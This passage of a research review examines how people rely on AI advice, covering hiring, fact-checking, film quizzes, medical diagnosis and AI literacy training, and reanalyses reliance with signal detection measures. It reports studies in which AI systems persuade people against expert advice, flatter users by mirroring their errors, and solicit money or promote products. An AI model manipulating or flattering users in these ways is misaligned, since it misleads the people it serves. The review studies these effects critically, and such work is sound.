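However, a wish to help disadvantaged groups cannot explain all of the result. For low-status jobs, incongruent advice recommended the White candidates and rejected the others, so following it denied Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants an interview. Participants who called the advice unimportant probably followed it for these jobs too. Without AI, the probability of favouring White candidates for high-status jobs was .493, so advice against those candidates could lower it by 49.3 points at most. An average shift of 49.3 points over both types of job therefore requires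 a shift at least as large for low-status jobs, assuming that these participants started at about the same level as everyone else. A wish to avoid stereotypes would fit better, because someone with that aim might also hesitate to pick a Hispanic applicant for a housekeeping job.

The experiment cannot show whether people missed the reversed bias or approved of it, because both lead to the same choices. The survey's closing questions covered the importance and quality of the advice, hiring experience, and familiarity with AI in hiring, but not whether participants had noticed that the AI favoured a racial group. A future study could separate the two explanations by asking people after each scenario whether they saw a pattern in the recommendations and, if so, whether they thought it was fair.

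In training, people who miss a reversed bias need practice looking for it, while those who see it and approve need to learn whether their employer and the law allow them to act on it.

### When attitudes do predict reliance

In other experiments, people who trust an AI more do follow it more. In a fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), the correlation between trust ratings and behaviour was .425. The 208 participants each saw eight claims, along with an AI's verdict on whether each claim was true and the two documents it had based that verdict on. For each claim, they chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, and afterwards rated their trust in the system.

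Differences in trust leave about 82% of the variation in reliance unexplained, since the square of .425 is about .18. If both measures follow a bell curve and we pick two participants at random, the more trusting one will also have followed the AI more often about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation between trust and following advice across all participants, but a negative one within each of the three groups, which saw different kinds of explanation. Three negative correlations can combine into a positive one only if the groups differ substantially in both trust and how often they follow advice, and the researchers found no such differences. One set of figures is therefore probably wrong. The positive correlation agrees with the paper's other calculations, but it would be unwise to rely on its exact size.

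Trust may have mattered more in this fact-checking task because doubtful participants could check the evidence and discover that the AI had misread it. People who trusted the AI less relied more on the documents, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In the resume experiment, doubtful participants could only reread four good resumes, which would not reveal which candidates to prefer.

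The type of trust also affects whether people follow advice. For *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a flood barrier in a fictional city. Participants then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again. In each version of the experiment, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

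Participants who considered the assistant competent were more likely to follow it (a standardised effect of .209, p = .040), but those who felt more emotional trust in it were not measurably more likely to do so. The first result is only modest evidence that trust leads to reliance, because the researchers measured trust after the decision. People who had changed their minds may have judged the assistant competent to justify the change.

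Yazan and colleagues also found a milder version of the contradiction in the resume experiment, where people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly considered the assistant less competent but followed it more. The researchers suggest that these people may have overestimated their ability to judge its arguments, or used its advice strategically without thinking highly of it. The study did not test either explanation.

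The link between attitudes and reliance looks much stronger when researchers ask what people intend to do. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, had 285 American adults rate financial advice for people in made-up situations. A model based mainly on these ratings explained 82.9% of the variation in intended reliance, meaning how comfortable participants said they would be following the advice. This figure is not directly comparable with the 18% from Warren and colleagues, because the model used several ratings and they used only trust. Part of the gap probably also arises because people who have just rated advice highly are likely to say on the same questionnaire that they would follow it.

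A question that seems to be about quality may measure intentions instead. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the rating labelled "reliable" measures how likely people said they would be to follow the adviser's recommendations in a real situation. A company that surveyed its recruiters this way would learn what they expect to do, but it would still have to compare their decisions with the AI's recommendations to find out what they actually do.

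### Stereotypes and onlookers

People's use of advice can also change for reasons that have little to do with how good they think it is. For example, they may follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which is called selective adherence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In one, people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The effect did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants, conducted shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used to police childcare benefits.

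In the resume experiment, however, severe incongruent advice moved participants about as far as congruent advice for high-status jobs, and further for low-status jobs.

The equal resumes may have given participants little opportunity for selective adherence, since those with no clear favourite had little for the advice to confirm. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests that people's response to AI advice depends on their existing confidence and on whether the advice confirms or contradicts their beliefs. A recruiter who already has an impression of an applicant might respond differently.

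Being watched can also change how people use advice. Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to categorise images. They made a first choice, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would evaluate their records and help to decide who received a better-paid second job. The specialist would see how accurate each worker's final answers were and, for some workers, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI.

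Workers whose use of the AI was private switched to its answer in 30.5% of cases, compared with 26.2% for workers whose use was visible. Accuracy was also lower in the visible group, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Workers in that group spent about two seconds longer on their first choices, but these were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at telling which recommendations to accept. Because Almog assigned workers to the groups at random, different opinions of the AI are unlikely to explain the result.

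The workers worried about how they would look. Almog let them choose whether their public feedback would emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their own judgment. When the feedback would also disclose how much they had used the AI, the share who chose confidence more than doubled. Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their strong records did not restore their use of the AI. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog told participants that the AI was right 85% of the time. They still used it less when others could see, even though the observers' opinions had no effect on their pay.

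The freelancers' fears were reasonable. Almog rehired some of the freelancers to rate other workers, with pay that depended only on how accurate their eventual partner would be. They still penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer.

In Almog's experiment, being watched led people to rely too little on AI advice, the opposite of what happened with the resumes. The same could happen in organisations that check for automation bias by counting how often reviewers overrule an AI. Reviewers who know about the count may reject more advice to look independent, without getting better at spotting which advice is wrong.

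## How people judge the quality of AI, and where they go wrong

Overruling an AI more often helps only if reviewers can tell when to do it. For each piece of advice, they need to estimate how often the AI is right about that type of case and how often they would be right without it, then go with whichever is more accurate.

### Comparing the AI's accuracy with your own

Suppose a reviewer has to make 100 yes-or-no decisions, 80 on ordinary cases and 20 on unusual ones. The AI gets 87.5% of the ordinary cases right but only half of the unusual ones. Working alone, the reviewer would get 70% of each type right.

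| How the reviewer uses the advice | Right on 80 ordinary cases | Right on 20 unusual cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows it | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Never follows it | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Follows it only on ordinary cases | 70 | 14 | 84 |
| Follows it only on unusual cases | 56 | 10 | 66 |

Overall, the AI is right 80% of the time and the reviewer 70%. A reviewer who knew only those two figures would follow the AI every time and make four more mistakes than necessary. The reviewer therefore needs an accuracy figure for each type of case, even if the overall figure is correct.

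The reviewer also has to recognise which type each case is. Someone who sorted the cases at random would get 75 right on average, five fewer than by accepting all the advice. With these figures, choosing by type beats always following the AI only if the reviewer classifies more than about 78% of each type correctly. A reviewer who can't do that would get more cases right by accepting all the advice, even though 20 of the verdicts would be wrong.

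The example also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Ibrahim and colleagues list the stakes as a third influence on reliance, alongside people's estimates of the AI's accuracy and of their own. A doctor might believe an AI is 90% likely to be right that a lump is harmless and still order a biopsy, because missing a cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test.

### Fluency, length and a confident tone

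People rarely have accuracy figures for each type of case, so they often judge an AI by how its answers sound. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested how well this works by showing 301 Americans answers from three language models, with explanations, and asking how likely each answer was to be correct. Each participant rated 40 answers to trivia questions or to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

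Participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, a participant would have rated the right one higher about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their possible answers did much better, at 75% to 78%. Users don't normally see these probabilities, and the explanations they read conveyed little of this information about which answers to doubt.

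In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Participants rated answers that began "I am sure" higher than those that began "I am not sure", which is sensible if the wording reflects the model's uncertainty. They also rated longer explanations higher, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For one model, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

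Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal probabilities. Participants' ratings became more accurate, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to do better than the AI. They were right on 33% of the questions where they rejected its answer, while the AI was right on 39% of them.

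The experiments probably exaggerate how much people overestimate AI in general. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. All three models are also now old. These limitations matter less for the finding that people struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Newer models may write more convincingly without giving people better grounds for judging them. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that citations, neat structure and assertive phrasing lead people to mistake polish for reliability. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) suggests this happens because people normally check their work when a task feels difficult, and an instant, fluent answer removes that feeling, especially for novices. Polished writing could mislead hiring managers who receive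 candidate summaries from recruiters, as some now do, but not those who see only a green tick beside a resume.

### Confidence in an AI that is mostly wrong

The gap between confidence and accuracy can become very large. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, and the language model Step 3.5 Flash got almost all of them wrong. Some participants could see the model's answers, and everyone could decline to answer.

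When people weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rating was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. (The previous section mislabelled the 27.5% and 75.9 figures.) Across the five experiments, people without AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, and people with AI between 1% and 6%.

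People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. The AI must therefore have led some participants away from correct answers they would otherwise have given, and encouraged others to answer when they didn't know.

In three of the experiments, the researchers offered some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. Under this rule, answering makes sense only if you are more than 50% sure. In one of these experiments, the researchers repeated the rule before every question, and participants still consulted the AI on about 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3 without payment. They answered 16% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 8%, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents each, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

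The drop in accuracy alone does not show poor judgment, because someone who usually gets good answers from AI has reason to expect another, and the researchers had picked questions to make this model fail. The more serious mistake was being so confident about this type of question. Film details resemble the unusual cases in the example above, but participants seem to have judged the AI by its general reputation. It is unclear how far the result extends, because all the questions were about films and the researchers did not test an AI that was usually right.

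### Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for AI

People often use what they know about other people to predict where an AI will succeed. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly do arithmetic, but inferring one skill from the other can fail with AI.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people use a language model's answer to one question to judge how it will do on another. Participants estimated how likely the model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change people's expectations about the other. When expectations did change, the changes followed patterns that software could partly predict. For example, people were more likely to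 change their estimate for a hard question after seeing the model get an easy one wrong than after seeing it get an easy one right.

Some of these inferences were wrong. After seeing a model correctly answer an economics question about saving and spending, participants became more confident that it could do a sum with small whole numbers, but it got the sum wrong. In another case, the model correctly worked out which position a football player ended up in, then failed on an almost identical question about a different player.

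Vafa and colleagues also argue that a more capable model can perform worse in practice if it encourages people to give it tasks it does badly. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it solve an advanced problem may give it all their mathematics, including the basic calculus it gets wrong.

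Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They used their software to predict people's expectations and compared eight models with those predictions. GPT-4 matched expectations best when a user needed to be only 50% sure of an answer before relying on the model, and worst when the user needed to be 99% sure. But at the 99% level, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, and no one in the comparison chose tasks for an AI.

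Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, compared ChatGPT 3.5 with people on 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT solved 82% of them and people solved 67% on average, but the problems that people found harder were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants still predicted that ChatGPT would do worse on those problems, although difficulty affected these predictions only about half as much as it affected their predictions about another person.

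The researchers then created a choice much like the one in the worked example. People got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each set right. The best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which would average 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 if the AI did everything.

Each of the 117 participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, and saw after each choice whether the one they had picked was right. They then set a final policy for each type of problem. Some participants saw an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers. Of these, 55% chose the best policy and 34% gave every problem to the AI. Of those who saw the AI as a plain "black box", 73% chose the best policy and 15% gave every problem to the AI. The groups were small, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

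Dreyfuss and Raux's explanation for the result is that someone who sees an AI beat people on hard problems concludes that it is more able in general, and so must also beat them on easy ones. In hiring, a manager who sees software summarize a complicated career well might assume it can also add up the candidate's years of experience correctly.

The same habit can make people reject a good system. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were all equally useless, but some were more understandable mistakes. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, which is a mistake a person could make. A recommendation for baby food would be a stranger mistake. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link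 to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. The chatbot was highly accurate overall, so the strange mistakes were a poor reason to avoid it.

### Little feedback and outdated experience

Participants in the mathematics experiment learned the result of every choice immediately, but many still settled on the wrong policy. Most decision makers get much less feedback, especially in hiring, where they don't find out how rejected candidates would have done. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* lists lack of feedback and poor understanding of AI's limits among the reasons people evaluate their own work superficially when they use AI.

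Even with complete feedback, a reviewer would take a long time to learn how accurate the AI is on unusual cases. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example learns the right answer in all 100 cases, and sees that the AI was right about 10 of the 20 unusual ones. With so few cases, the AI's true accuracy on that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. That range includes the reviewer's own 70% accuracy, so the reviewer still couldn't be sure that overruling the AI on unusual cases was right. One person's experience is therefore a weak guide to rare types of case. An organisation that pooled results from all its reviewers would learn faster.

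By the time people have learned where an AI fails, the AI may have changed. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro also tried their film questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Someone who had learned from Step 3.5 Flash never to ask an AI about film details would now reject many correct answers.

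Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy on the 20 unusual cases from 50% to 75%. Following it every time now gives 85 right decisions, while the reviewer who still overrules it on unusual cases gets 84, as before. Overruling it on those cases used to be the best policy and is now slightly harmful, but the reviewer couldn't tell this from their own results, which would be the same as before. Updates could also make a system worse at some tasks, and people going by past experience would then rely on it too much. In a theoretical model of a technology that keeps improving, Dreyfuss and Raux find that people who judge AI by human standards adopt it too late and then use it for too much.

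### Feeling AI-literate

People who say they know a lot about AI are not always better at judging it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 Americans answer 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. Participants got 13.0 right on average but thought they had got 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7.

Participants also rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Those who claimed more technical understanding tended to overestimate their scores more (correlation 0.21). The correlation was 0.20 in a second experiment, in which 245 people used ChatGPT and expected a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. Claimed technical understanding had no measurable link with how many questions people got right.

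These correlations are weak. Self-rated technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The links with critical appraisal and practical use are even weaker, and most are too small to distinguish from chance.

Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The experiments don't show that AI literacy causes the overconfidence. People who tend to overrate themselves would probably rate both their AI knowledge and their logic highly, which would produce the same correlation even if learning about AI had no effect on confidence.

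It is also doubtful that using AI made people more overconfident. In the second experiment, the 207 people who worked without ChatGPT got 9.7 questions right but thought they had got 13.6. They overestimated by 3.9 questions, compared with 3.8 for people who used it. Welsch suggests that people who send a single prompt and accept the answer miss cues that would help them judge their performance, but people who had worked through every question themselves were no better at judging theirs. A reviewer who thinks they are right 68% of the time when the true figure is 49% will overrule an AI too often.

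The most relevant evidence for hiring comes from *Explained, yet misunderstood*, in which Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants. The dashboard was modelled on a real product. The managers judged whether five statements about it were true, false or impossible to determine from the dashboard. They then saw a version with one of three kinds of explanation: the features that mattered most to the ranking, what would have to change for a different result, or the general criteria the AI used. The table groups the managers by self-rated AI literacy and shows each of the three groups' average scores out of five, before and after the explanation was added.

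| Explanation added | Low self-rated literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 |
| What would change the result | 2.93 → 2.36 | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 | 2.68 → 2.20 | 2.48 → 2.04 |

Before seeing any explanations, managers who rated their AI literacy highest understood the dashboard least, and this was true in every explanation group. Nobody did very well compared with the 1.67 that random guessing would score. The managers who rated themselves highest may have done worst because the dashboard didn't give enough information to judge some statements, and they filled the gap with their own assumptions instead of answering that it was missing. Kalff and Simbeck suggest that these managers were overconfident.

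With explanations, however, the high-literacy group scored best for two of the three types, and its 3.35 with the list of important features is the highest score in the table. Kalff and Simbeck warn that this group's starting score of 1.98 was oddly low, which may exaggerate the improvement but does not account for the high final score. People who consider themselves AI-literate therefore do not always understand less.

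The managers' opinions of the explanations were less reliable. Those with medium or high self-rated literacy rated the dashboard higher on qualities such as usefulness and transparency after the researchers added any of the three explanations. They did so even for the ranking criteria, which lowered their scores for understanding the dashboard. An employer that chose software by asking its most confident users which explanations helped could easily pick the wrong one.

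Both studies relied on people's ratings of their own AI literacy and did not test their knowledge. People who know more about AI may still judge it better, so Kalff and Simbeck recommend objective tests. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how well they managed their use of a language model in a science task, or how well they did on the task. After a workshop, their behaviour changed more clearly than their self-ratings did, so a questionnaire alone could have missed most of the effect.

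## What AI literacy training has done to reliance

Training can make people accept less AI advice without making them better at judging it. A trial that measured only how often people followed wrong recommendations would make this training look successful.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists separate these effects with signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements made from uncertain evidence. Applied to AI advice, the theory assumes that each recommendation seems more or less sound to the reviewer. Right advice seems sounder on average, but some wrong advice seems sounder than some right advice. Sensitivity, written d′, is the difference between how sound right and wrong advice seem on average, measured in standard deviations. The threshold is how sound a recommendation has to seem before the reviewer accepts it.

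To calculate d′, researchers take the share of right advice that people accepted and the share of wrong advice that they accepted. They convert each share into a position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. They then subtract the value for wrong advice from the value for right advice.

Suppose a reviewer accepts 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. Her d′, which measures how well she tells the two apart, is 1. After a stern warning, she accepts 50% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice. Her over-reliance has fallen by two thirds, but her d′ is still 1 because she has only raised her threshold for accepting advice.

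A higher threshold for accepting advice can still be useful. If most of the advice is wrong, as in the film quiz described in the previous section, accepting less of both the good and the bad advice can prevent more mistakes than it causes. If most of the advice is right, a higher threshold will usually cause more mistakes than it prevents.

### A four-minute text

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. Nineteen spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading about how ChatGPT generates text, what mistakes it makes and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real errors. The other 17 read only a general introduction, which took 0.9 minutes. All the students then worked through eight mathematics puzzles, each with a ChatGPT recommendation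 that they could use or reject. Four of the recommendations were right and four were wrong.

The trained students accepted 48.7% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9% for the untrained students, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trained students also rejected 36.8% of the right recommendations, compared with 19.1% for the untrained students, a statistically significant difference.

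These averages give a d′ of about 0.73 without training and 0.37 with it. The trained students accepted less right advice and less wrong advice, but the drop was larger for right advice. They accepted 56% of the recommendations, compared with 68% for untrained students, and chose correctly whether to use them 57% of the time, compared with 62.5%. The gap in correct choices would be wider with a more accurate AI. If ChatGPT had been right 80% of the time and the students had accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the study, the trained group would have chosen correctly 61% of the time and the untrained group 73.5%.

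The sample of 36 students is too small to show that training made them worse at judging advice. The drop in d′ is about as large as its standard error, assuming that the amounts of right and wrong advice a student accepted were unrelated. The text may have had no effect on sensitivity, or even slightly improved it. The evidence for a higher threshold is somewhat stronger, but it comes from the same small sample.

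Puppart and Aru doubt that the text made students more averse to ChatGPT in general, because this should have reduced over-reliance too. But over-reliance fell by 7 percentage points, and the trial was too small to detect a change of that size reliably. The time students took to decide is also consistent with a change in their threshold for accepting advice. Students who spent longer on the wrong recommendations tended to accept fewer of them, and the same was true of the right ones.

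Students who rejected wrong advice often still failed to find the right answer. Across both groups, students rejected wrong recommendations 69 times. They then picked the right answer from four options in 22 of those cases, or 32%, when guessing would have given 25%. Teaching people to doubt an AI won't improve many decisions if they can't solve the problem without it.

The text's content may also have been part of the problem. Trained students reported learning more than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not measurably more about its limitations. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known about these. If so, the text mostly repeated a general warning and gave them no way to tell which of the eight answers it applied to.

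### Urging people to be sceptical

Directly telling people to be sceptical did no better in a larger study. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments from Paderborn University in Germany, with 131 participants in total. Depending on the experiment, participants sorted geometric shapes into two categories or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. They first did the task alone, then repeated it on another day with advice from a simulated AI.

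The researchers told one group that the AI was very good but not perfect, and that they should use it. They told the other group that the AI's errors could be obvious to people and that human intuition was useful for spotting them. They told this second group to stay cautious and decide case by case when to rely on the AI.

The cautious group's final answers matched 44.2% of the wrong advice and 85.1% of the right advice, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% for the other group. This gives a d′ of about 1.19 for the cautious group and 1.17 for the other, so the instruction changed almost nothing. A more detailed analysis that accounted for how well each person had done alone found that the cautious group benefited slightly less from right advice. Any extra protection against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance.

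Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, got better results from a one-sentence warning. In their first experiment, 175 Spanish university students imagined they were doctors diagnosing a fictional disease. They classified 60 pictures of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, with a recommendation from a simulated AI above each picture. The AI was wrong about ten samples, all with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells.

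Students who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of these ten samples, compared with 29% for students given no information about its accuracy. The warning did not measurably reduce accuracy when the AI was right. In a second experiment, with 198 adults, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%, with almost no change on the other samples.

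The first experiment is less conclusive than these figures suggest, because the groups differed clearly only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. Students who read a third version of the message, which said that 80% of the recommendations were correct, had an error rate of 20%. This was not reliably different from the 13% for students who read that 20% were wrong, so the experiment does not show that the negative wording works better.

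The table compares the two groups in each of three studies. The d′ values are calculated from the group averages, and those for the tissue samples are rough because people made so few mistakes when the AI was right.

| Study | What people read or heard | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 0.73 |
| Puppart and Aru | Text on how ChatGPT works and fails | 63.2% | 48.7% | 0.37 |
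| Peters and Scharlau | Make use of the AI | 85.9% | 46.0% | 1.17 |
| Peters and Scharlau | Stay cautious | 85.1% | 44.2% | 1.19 |
| Vicente and Matute | No accuracy information | 99% | 29% | 2.9 |
| Vicente and Matute | 20% of the advice is wrong | 98% | 13% | 3.3 |

The most likely reason the results differ is that people could easily check the advice about the tissue samples. The answer was visible in the picture, and everyone had practised with feedback until they could classify at least five out of six samples correctly. When a warning prompted them to look again, they could usually see that the AI was wrong. The Estonian students faced puzzles that many of them could not solve, and the Paderborn participants were often unsure about the images even without AI. The studies differ in many other ways, so this explanation needs testing, ideally by giving the same warning with easy and hard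 versions of one task.

Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not protect people either. Vicente and Matute asked students afterwards to estimate the AI's error rate, which was 16.7%. Students who had been given no accuracy information estimated 22.3% on average. Their estimate was closer than that of either informed group, but they had followed more of the AI's wrong advice.

In a third experiment, people who received the warning and the AI's advice still made more mistakes than people who classified the samples without AI.

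### Doctors with 20 hours of training

The best-known trials of trained professionals do not measure what the training achieved, though longer courses could be expected to do more than a warning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. In the summer of 2025, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

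According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. Doctors given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

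These averages include the three cases with sound advice, so they understate the effect of each planted error. If the second group did as well as the first on those cases, it must have scored about 62% on the other three, a drop of roughly 23 points.

All 44 doctors had taken the course before the researchers divided them into groups. The trial shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable to bad advice, but it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. Measuring the course's effect would require a comparison group that had not taken it.

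The same problem affects an earlier trial by the Lahore researchers, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. They trained 60 doctors and then gave half of them access to a language model. Among the 58 who finished, doctors with the model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, in about the same time. Because both groups had been trained, the trial tested the effect of access to the model, not the effect of the training, yet the paper presents the result as evidence of a critical need for AI education.

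*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a vignette trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and says that other recent work suggests larger benefits when access to the model comes with AI literacy training. Training may explain the larger benefits, but so may other differences between the trials, such as their doctors, cases and models.

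The Lahore trials show that trained doctors can make both kinds of mistake. In the trial with planted errors, they over-relied on bad advice. In the earlier one, the model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they would have done better on average by submitting its answers. But LUMS, the Lahore university, says that doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed. A course could use this kind of information to teach doctors when to overrule the model.

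Rejecting the AI altogether would probably be worse than trusting it too much. Even doctors given AI advice with planted errors scored 73.3%, compared with 42.6% for doctors without a model in the earlier trial. The two trials may have used cases of different difficulty, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Practising with a language model

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 76 of the 116 French pupils attended a two-hour workshop. They were taught how language models work and why they fail, then discussed common faults in a model's answers. Afterwards, they worked in small groups with a goal and a suggested prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result, and revised the prompt or asked another question if necessary.

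All 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, and those who had attended the workshop did so two days after it. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Both groups accepted the good prompts at similar rates, 74.4% for workshop pupils and 79.2% for the others.

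The workshop also seems to have improved pupils' judgements of the chatbot's answers. Pupils in both groups judged answers more accurately after good prompts than after incomplete ones, and this difference was larger among those who had attended. This evidence is encouraging but slightly indirect, because the analysis related pupils' judgements to the quality of the prompt rather than to a separate check of every answer.

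Pupils' d′ for accepting good prompts and rejecting incomplete ones was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the workshop helped pupils act on the problems they noticed more than it helped them notice problems. This fits the finding that the workshop's effect was largest on the follow-up questions. It would also explain why only pupils who had not attended did worse when they replaced a good prompt with their own.

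Final scores were only slightly higher with the workshop, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. The researchers assigned whole classes according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed from the start, for example in science ability. They also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If weaker pupils were more likely to be absent, excluding them would have made the workshop look more effective than it was.

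A more specific course on dealing with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong, had mixed results. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), sixty adults with little chatbot experience ranked items for imaginary survival situations, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before training and twice afterwards.

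All participants watched a video about AI and sycophancy. One group then learned general ways to write clearer prompts, while the other learned to leave their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence. After the second training, the odds that the AI would put an item in the same wrong position as the user had were about a quarter of what they would otherwise have been.

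However, the AI still included users' wrong items in its ranking about as often as before, and people's final rankings did not measurably improve. The reduction in mirroring may also be partly a statistical artefact. Before the training, the AI's rankings matched users' errors more closely in the specially trained group on a related measure, and unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement.

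The result also shows that judging output has a limit. If a user's prompt contains a mistake, the AI may repeat it, and the user may then treat the answer as independent confirmation. Koyuturk and colleagues conclude that training may need to be combined with changes to the AI systems.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of practice. In LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes, people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate sample answers, and then choose which of two responses would earn a higher reward. They also see how a model can pick up stereotypes and learn to write persuasively.

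About half of the 274 Americans in the experiment completed LLMimic, and the rest watched a video about the history of AI. Each then talked to an AI that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or promoted certain hotels. No real money changed hands. LLMimic reduced the AI's odds of success by 42%. For example, a 50% success rate would fall to about 37%.

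The AI's success rate fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, which suggests that the training made people less willing to accept the AI's proposals in general. Fan and colleagues see some signs of better discernment. For example, among people who agreed to pay, those who had completed LLMimic gave more than the others to the charity and less to the AI with no cause. But those comparisons cover only people the AI had persuaded, and the researchers did not report them as statistically reliable. None of the scenarios had a right answer, so the experiment can't measure how well people tell right advice from wrong.

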